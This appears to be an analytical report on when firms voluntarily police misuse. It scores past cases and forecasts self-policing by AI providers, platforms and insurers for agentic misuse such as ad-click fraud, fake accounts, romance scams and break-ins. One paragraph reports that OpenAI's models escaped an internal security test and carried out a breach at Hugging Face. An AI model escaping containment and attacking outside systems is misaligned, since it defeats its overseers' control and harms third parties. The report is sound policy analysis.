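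In an internal analysis, Meta estimated that liability for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion. That is more than the $7 billion a year it earned worldwide from its higher-risk scam ads, and far more than the $1 billion it expected to pay in fines. A company that opposes a rule may overstate its cost, but if liability cost Meta anywhere near that much, it would become profitable to remove many of the ads it has tolerated.

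### What liability can cost honest people

Critics of liability reply that fear of being sued makes companies block too much. Copyright law offers good evidence for this. A platform risks damages if it ignores a valid notice but usually owes the uploader nothing if it removes a lawful video in good faith, so when in doubt, removing the video is cheaper.

YouTube judged that over 6 percent of the videos people asked it to remove through its public form in the second half of 2023 were targets of false ownership claims. It says it caught and rejected these, but it can't count the ones it missed. In the same six months, uploaders disputed about 4.2 million Content ID claims and won two-thirds of the disputes. In one well-known case, a news channel uploaded public NASA footage of a Mars rover and ended up making claims against other channels that used the footage, including NASA's own.

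These numbers don't give an error rate, because uploaders disputed fewer than 1 percent of the claims and a claimant who doesn't reply within 30 days loses automatically. Many uploaders with a good case may never dispute a claim, because they don't know how or fear losing their channel.

The 2018 law that removed some of websites' Section 230 protection from sex-trafficking claims is another warning. Craigslist, a classified-ads site, closed its entire personals section within days of Congress passing the law, which also shut out people who were only looking for a date. Spier and Van Loo, who generally favor more liability, report wide criticism that the law failed to reduce trafficking. Some critics also argue that it made sex work more dangerous.

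Liability can also favor large companies. YouTube has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its copyright tools, an amount a new video site could not match. In Britain, the repayment policies added an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year to payment firms' costs, not counting refunds. The regulator found no evidence that firms had left the market or that customers had become much more careless, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction in payment fraud* (2026). That is reassuring, but one year is a short time to judge how a rule affects competition.

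The damage seems to depend on whether a company risks losing customers over its mistakes. A British bank that holds up an honest payment annoys a customer who can move to another bank. Frontier Economics found more delays in some cases but limited evidence of wider harm. People who upload videos to YouTube have few comparable alternatives, so YouTube has less reason to avoid removing too much.

### Signs that the law is the cause

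The comparisons suggest several signs that an assessor can look for, each of which could also have another explanation.

| Sign | Example | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effort stops at a border | Meta verified all advertisers in Taiwan but not in most other countries | Fraud or costs differ between countries |
| Effort follows the announcement or start of a rule | British banks added controls after 2023 | Technology or other rules changed too |
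| Firms whose liability rose most change most | Banks outside the voluntary code made bigger investments | They had more catching up to do |
| A firm acts on one harm and neglects a similar one | YouTube has a takedown system for copyright but not for defamation | One is easier to detect |
| Effort falls when liability falls | Internet providers might stop disconnecting infringers after the Cox ruling | They may be cutting costs generally |

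An assessor should date a law's influence from the first credible threat of a rule, because firms often act before the rule takes effect. For example, the largest American phone companies began digitally signing calls around their TRACED Act deadline, but did some of the preparation earlier.

When a company does more than the law requires, this suggests it had commercial reasons to act. Google's opt-out deadline for bulk senders is much shorter than the CAN-SPAM Act's, so the Act can't explain the shorter deadline. Match's face checks also went beyond what its settlement with the FTC required, though the company may still have feared regulators.

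An assessor can be more confident that the law was responsible when two signs of its effect appear together and no single alternative explains both. The British banks outside the voluntary code may have invested heavily because their defenses were behind everyone else's, but that doesn't explain why the code's more experienced members also strengthened their checks on incoming money. Both groups now had to pay for fraud that they had previously been able to leave to someone else.

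## Forecasting self-policing for a given agentic misuse

A forecaster can turn the eight questions into seven features and mark each one yes, partly or no for a given firm and misuse. Each yes is a reason to expect the firm to police that misuse voluntarily.

| Feature | What a yes means |
| --- | --- |
| Exit | The victims are the firm's customers or users and can leave |
| Visibility | The victims can notice the abuse and know which firm let it through |
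| Revenue | The firm earns little from the misuse |
| Numbers | Removal doesn't lower a user, subscriber or activity figure that investors or customers watch |
| Detection | The firm can find the misuse while blocking few honest customers |
| Substitutes | A blocked misuser can't easily return or do the same harm through another firm |
| Without law | The firm makes the effort even where no law or legal threat calls for it |

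Yes counts as 1, partly or unknown as 0.5, and no as 0. The table has no row for whether removal pays because the other answers together give a rough estimate of it.

### Scoring the past cases

The seven kinds of misuse give nine rows, because two of them involved firms or periods with very different results.

| Misuse and firm | Exit | Visibility | Revenue | Numbers | Detection | Substitutes | Without law | Score | What happened |
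| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email spam, Gmail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 6.5 | Suppressed |
| Dating scams, Tinder from 2025 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | 5 | Reduced, with many left |
| Click fraud, Google search ads | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | 4.5 | Mostly suppressed |
| AI sexual images, OpenAI in 2022 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4.5 | Blocked from the start |
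| Bot farms, Twitter in 2018 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | 3 | Large purge under political pressure |
| Scam ads, Meta | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | 3 | Largely tolerated |
| AI sexual images, xAI | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | 2.5 | Tolerated until outsiders intervened |
| Dating scams, Match.com to 2018 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | 2 | Allegedly tolerated for free users |
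| Robocalls, wholesale carriers | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | 2 | Tolerated |

The scores broadly match what happened, but not always. Tinder scores higher than Google's search ads, although scammers were still matching with large numbers of Tinder users in 2025. Twitter and Meta have the same score, yet Twitter removed tens of millions of accounts and its share price fell as a result, while Meta's staff had a limit on how much revenue they could lose.

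The seven features don't cover whether somebody other than the victim might take money or access away from the firm, so a forecaster should check for that separately. In OpenAI's row, for example, the women in fake nudes had no dealings with OpenAI, but it blocked the pictures anyway, probably because it wanted business customers who would have objected.

The last feature is also partly circular, because a firm that polices a misuse where no law requires it is already doing what we want to predict. Removing its column hardly changes the order, but OpenAI's lead over xAI shrinks from two points to one.

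### What nine rows can support

These scores give a ranking, not a probability, so a score of 4.5 doesn't mean that a firm has a 64 percent chance of policing the misuse.

The features came from the same cases they appear to explain, and with so few cases almost any list would fit. There are 512 ways to label nine cases as policed or tolerated. If the cases' answers differed enough, a forecaster who could freely choose the feature weights and passing score could reproduce 510 of them, including nearly all those in which Gmail tolerates spam. Weighting the features equally removes most of this freedom, but choosing them after seeing the results restores some of it.

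The method needs to be tested on cases that weren't used to design it. Even nine correct forecasts in a row would show only that it is probably right at least 72 percent of the time, because a less accurate method would get all nine right less than 5 percent of the time.

The answers are matters of judgment too. If someone else scored Meta one step higher on two features, its total would rise from 3 to 4, so a gap of a point or less between two firms means little. The cases are also unusual, since most became famous through a scandal, a lawsuit or a leak, and firms that dealt with misuse before anyone noticed it are missing.

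### Features that could decide alone

A firm that can't detect a misuse can't remove it, so a "no" for detection is enough to forecast that self-policing will fail. None of the nine rows has a "no" in the detection column, perhaps because firms that don't see misuse rarely end up in a scandal. An open-weight developer whose model is already on other people's computers would get a "no".

Revenue alone separates the firms in the table that acted from those that didn't almost as well as all seven features together. The four firms that earned little from the misuse all acted, while the other three tolerated a great deal of it. This fits the earlier calculation of when removal pays. But small revenue only removes an obstacle to acting. Apple and Google, for example, earned almost nothing from nudification apps and still hosted dozens of them.

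If the people harmed by a misuse can't take their business elsewhere, the company is less likely to police it, but this is a weaker predictor than Spier and Van Loo's argument about bystanders suggests. xAI and the wholesale carriers fit their argument, but OpenAI doesn't.

Substitutes matter more to the victims than to the firm, so the forecaster should predict the firm's effort and the fall in harm separately.

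### Scores for four agentic misuses

The forecasts run through the end of 2027 and assume no new laws. For break-ins, the receiving firm is the company under attack.

| Misuse and firm | Exit | Visibility | Revenue | Numbers | Detection | Substitutes | Without law | Score | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ad clicks, AI provider | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | 3.5 | Acts mainly on complaints |
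| Ad clicks, search engine | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | 4.5 | Filters fraud but bills for many honest agents |
| Fake accounts, AI provider | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | 3 | Bans the networks it finds |
| Fake accounts, social network | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | 2.5 | Removes crude bots and tolerates convincing ones |
| Romance scams, AI provider | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | 3 | Bans the networks it finds |
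| Romance scams, an app like Tinder | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | 4 | Keeps strengthening identity checks |
| Break-ins, AI provider | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | 4 | Guards its best models closely |
| Break-ins, target company | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | 5 | Defends itself, often too little |

The providers all get a "yes" for revenue and numbers. This assumes that misusers are a small share of their business, which outsiders can't check. They get a "partly" in the last column because they ban misusers even though no law requires them to, but their own liability is still unsettled.

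### Agents that click advertisements

A search engine will probably keep filtering clicks from agents sent by rivals or dishonest publishers, because advertisers who sell online can see how much they spend on ads for each sale. It has less reason to stop billing for clicks from agents that compare prices, since a real shopper sent each one.

The AI provider gains or loses little from either kind of click unless it also sells advertising, as Google does. It will probably close an account when an ad network complains, but is unlikely to look for such accounts on its own.

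Agents could also make small attacks worthwhile. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that cheap agents will take on many tasks that people would never have attempted. They mean tasks like finding a plumber, but the argument also applies to sabotage. If each visit by an agent costs 20 cents and an accounting firm pays $10 per ad click, someone could use up the firm's $100 daily ad budget for $2.

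The forecast is weakest on detection. The instruction to click an ad and leave appears in the AI provider's records, while the search engine sees only a visitor who didn't buy. If most agents carried a provider's signature, the search engine could complain about particular accounts or discount all of that provider's clicks, and both scores would rise. The number to watch is the share of ad clicks that lead to a sale, as measured by advertisers, with identified agents counted separately from other visitors.

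### Agents that run fake accounts

The social network scores lowest of the eight. An agent that posts sensibly and answers questions counts as an active user and may keep real people on the site. The people who talk to it can't tell that anything is wrong. The network will probably continue to delete bots that annoy users, but be slower to look for ones nobody complains about.

Providers will keep banning the operations they find. This probably won't reduce the number of fake accounts much, because an open-weight model is good enough to write a plausible comment. Some customers will also try to stay hidden. Shahidi and colleagues list wanting to hide one's identity among the ordinary reasons for using an agent.

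The forecast would change most if networks' headline figures counted only users they had verified as people, because deleting other accounts would then not lower those figures. The forecast could also be too pessimistic about networks that sell most of their ads to large brands, if those brands started paying for independent checks of who sees the ads.

The market price of accounts that are several months old is the main indicator to track, because it should rise if platforms get better at finding agents. Demand also moves the price, so comparing several platforms over the same months is better than following one.

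### Agents that conduct romance scams

An app like Tinder scores one point lower here than in the table of past cases, because a fluent agent gives the victim little to notice and the app's software less to detect in the messages. The app still loses subscribers if users stop trusting it, and it has found that face checks cost it little, so it will probably extend them.

A site that charges for each message would score only 2 by the same method, because it makes more money every week that the agent keeps the conversation going.

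The AI provider is again dealing with strangers. It will probably catch large operations, which leave patterns across accounts, more often than small ones.

The main weakness in self-policing here is the delay between the app's part in the scam and the loss. The scammer moves the conversation to WhatsApp after a few days and asks for money weeks later. By then, the dating app and the victim may not connect the request to the original match. If banks could recover part of each refund from the app where the scam began, the app would have a reason to follow up. But scammers might get past face checks by paying real people to register, which would lower the app's detection score.

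Reported losses arrive too late to be much use. A better measure is the share of dating-app users who say, in a regular independent survey, that a match has asked them for money in the past three months. This also counts attempts that failed.

### Agents that break into other companies' networks

Some victims of computer break-ins are the AI provider's own business customers, and hackers often pay with stolen cards or keys, so the provider scores higher on self-policing here than it does for fraud against individuals. It will probably keep strict limits on its most capable models and give fuller access to security testers whose identity it has checked. The revenue from those testers is the main reason it won't refuse all hacking tasks.

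The greatest weakness of self-policing is that banned hackers can turn to other models. Rescorla (2026) argues that it isn't practical to stop skilled users from misusing models. The number of break-ins could rise even if the provider makes a considerable effort.

The target company has the strongest incentive of the eight because it is the victim. Yet British officials found that ordinary security practice would have stopped nearly all the recent attacks they saw. Companies fall short partly because they don't bear the whole loss. When a clinic loses its patients' records, much of the harm falls on the patients. A small company may also lack the staff to install updates quickly, whatever its incentives.

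A forecaster counting how often AI companies act against misuse should exclude incidents caused by the companies' own failures. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported a breach that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish (Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026)). It looked like the work of a criminal. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* explains that OpenAI then disclosed that its own models had escaped from an internal security test, so no customer misuse was involved. OpenAI's response is evidence of how it deals with its own failures, but it is little evidence of what the company would do if a paying customer attacked Hugging Face.

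Providers would be less likely to police themselves if open-weight models caught up with the best hosted ones, because strict limits would then drive away security testers without hindering hackers. The best indicator is the share of investigated break-ins in which the attacker used a hosted model, and the best sources are firms such as Mandiant, which investigate attacks for the victims. If that share falls while the total number of investigated break-ins rises, providers are policing their own services and attackers are moving elsewhere.

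### Payment fraud by agents

Two of the four misuses usually end in a payment or the theft of something valuable, so payment firms could make up for weak policing elsewhere. Data from 2025 and 2026 show concern about fraud by agents, but no source gives a clear count of such fraud.

Visa reported that malicious transactions started by bots rose 25 percent over six months, and 40 percent in the United States. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported the same figures that November, along with a rise of more than 450 percent in dark-web posts about "AI Agent" tools. Bots include simple scripts that have existed for decades, so the transaction figures don't isolate AI agents, and posts about a tool don't show that anyone used it for fraud. Neither source gives the starting numbers, so the increases could represent large or trivial sums.

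PYMNTS's *57% of Large Firms Report Bot or Agent Incidents or Losses* (2026) has a similar problem, because its headline combines bots with agents and incidents with losses. American Banker's *Payment fraud continues to vex consumers and banks* cites an estimate by the research firm Javelin that identity fraud and scams totaled $38 billion in 2025, down from $47 billion the year before. Fraud by agents may have grown over that period, but not enough to raise the total.

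Agents can be victims of fraud as well as tools for it. Visa describes fake shops that criminals build to attract shopping agents with very low prices and pages that pass automated checks. The agent pays with stored card details, which the criminals then use elsewhere. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that agents' mistakes may not be independent. Unlike a person's mistake, which affects one customer, a model's mistake about a fake shop may be repeated for every customer who uses that model.

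Payment firms police fraud hardest when they know who will pay for it, but that is unsettled when an AI agent makes the purchase. Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report 2025* found that early trials of shopping by agents had brought new fraud risks and unclear liability. PYMNTS's *Agentic Payments Are About to Break the Meaning of an Authorized Transaction* (2026) relays a payments executive's view that banks will have to prove who gave the agent permission to spend. Until liability is settled, the bank, the shop and the AI provider can each hope that one of the others will bear the loss.

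Merchants have the most immediate problem, because when a buyer disputes a card payment and wins, the merchant can lose both the goods and the money. In November 2026 the shop software company Shopify began to give merchants more evidence for disputes over orders that agents placed, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). Merchants are Shopify's customers, so it had a commercial reason to help them. Such evidence can protect an honest shop from a buyer who denies an order, but it doesn't help a buyer whose agent chose a fake shop.

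Better payment checks may also push criminals towards deceiving people. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) identified nearly $1 billion in attempted scams in the second half of 2025 and said attackers were moving to less defended targets. It found the worst failures at boundaries between institutions "where incentives and visibility are misaligned". A romance scam run by an agent crosses several of those boundaries, and the victim approves the payment, so a check for stolen cards won't stop it.

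### Whether insurers and business buyers demand misuse controls

An insurer could require an AI company to adopt controls before selling it a policy, much as a fire insurer may require sprinklers. But it has a reason to do so only for harm it might have to pay for.

Suppose customers of an agent developer do $1 million of harm to strangers each year, and courts make the developer pay a tenth of it, which its insurer covers. A control that halves the misuse saves the strangers $500,000 and the insurer $50,000. The insurer will demand the control if it costs $30,000, but not if it costs $100,000. If courts award the strangers nothing, the insurer has no reason to demand the control at any price, because insurance only passes on the pressure that liability creates.

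Many insurers are trying to avoid AI claims. Fenwick, a law firm, describes a standard generative AI exclusion for general liability policies that an industry body introduced in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use such exclusions, though nobody yet knew how many would use them. A lawyer quoted in the article expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers might charge extra to cover the risk instead, because businesses would find a policy without AI cover unattractive. An insurer has a reason to inspect a customer's use of AI only if it covers the risk.

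The largest providers may end up bearing the risk themselves. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits that insurers wouldn't fully cover. EconoFact explains that insurers lack reliable data on AI losses. A provider that pays its own claims has a strong incentive to avoid them, but no insurer checks its precautions. The claims also mostly concern matters other than agentic misuse, with copyright, patents and privacy featuring prominently in the lawsuits that Insurance Journal describes.

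Where insurers do examine AI agents, they mostly ask whether the agents could hurt the company that uses them. Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* lists the permissions a company gives its agents and the safeguards that apply before the agents act. A report by the Geneva Association, an insurers' group, found that insurers were still testing how to vet AI risks (cited in IT Brew, 2025).

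The clearest attempt to go further comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and sells insurance for them. In Fortune (2025), one of its founders argued that insurance could align incentives where voluntary promises had failed and regulation was hard to get right.

A July 2026 version of the standard divides controls into things a vendor "should" do and things it "may" do. This version accompanied *Response to Consultation*, which AIUC submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators.

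| Risk | Under "should" | Under "may" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent makes unsafe use of its tools | Limits on tools and spending, and outside tests every quarter | Human approval for sensitive actions |
| Users break the rules on acceptable use | Written rules, and tools to detect and monitor breaches | Real-time monitoring, blocking or alerts |
| Customers use the agent for hacking | The model developer's test results on hacking ability and safeguards | Detecting and blocking malicious requests |
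| Customers use it for weapons of mass harm | The model developer's test results and safeguards | Monitoring for such attempts |

The standard is much firmer about preventing agents from harming their buyers than about preventing buyers from using agents to harm others. A vendor could follow every "should" on hacking by filing the model developer's test results, without blocking any hackers itself. The row on acceptable use is more useful, because a vendor that followed it seriously would find some misuse.

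Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls in the standard's safety and society sections. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, which Zeltser compares to the credit-rating agencies that, before 2008, took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. That is a fair answer for agents that harm their buyers, because the buyers will file claims, but a weaker one for fraud victims who have no claim to make.

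Business buyers could matter more than insurers because they can object to misuse that doesn't harm them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that promotes security standards, describes customers and purchasing departments pressing suppliers to show how they govern AI. Zeltser considers such demand the clearest reason to seek the certificate. But buyers seem to ask mainly whether an agent will leak their data or act without permission. There is little evidence yet that they ask how a supplier deals with customers who defraud strangers.

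These pressures are therefore not enough to raise the low scores for fake accounts and romance scams. They might justify adding half a point to the score for break-ins, since companies that buy AI services are also potential targets. A better reason to raise a score would be a contract that lets a large buyer leave if the provider allows other customers' misuse to continue, especially if the buyer has already used that clause.

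### Common errors

Forecasters should judge each firm separately, though they often judge the whole industry, because firms in the same industry can have different incentives. This is true of dating sites that sell subscriptions and those that sell messages, and it was true of OpenAI and xAI over fake nudes. A forecast should name the firm, and also the product if the firm sells several at different prices.

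Another mistake is to treat the number of removals as proof of success. Visa reported blocking 13 percent more attacks in which criminals guess card details by trying many combinations, which could mean better defences or just more attacks. It also reported that losses from these attacks fell by 16 percent, which is more useful evidence, although it still comes from Visa. Choosing a measure of the remaining harm in advance prevents a forecaster from later picking whichever number supports the forecast.

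A firm's stake can also change. An AI provider that switched from flat subscriptions to charging per use could start to profit from a fraudster whose behavior hadn't changed. If it began to sell advertising, it would earn money from long conversations with a fake companion, though it would also gain advertisers as customers who could object. A forecaster should record the firm's prices and headline figures next to each score, and score the firm again when they change.
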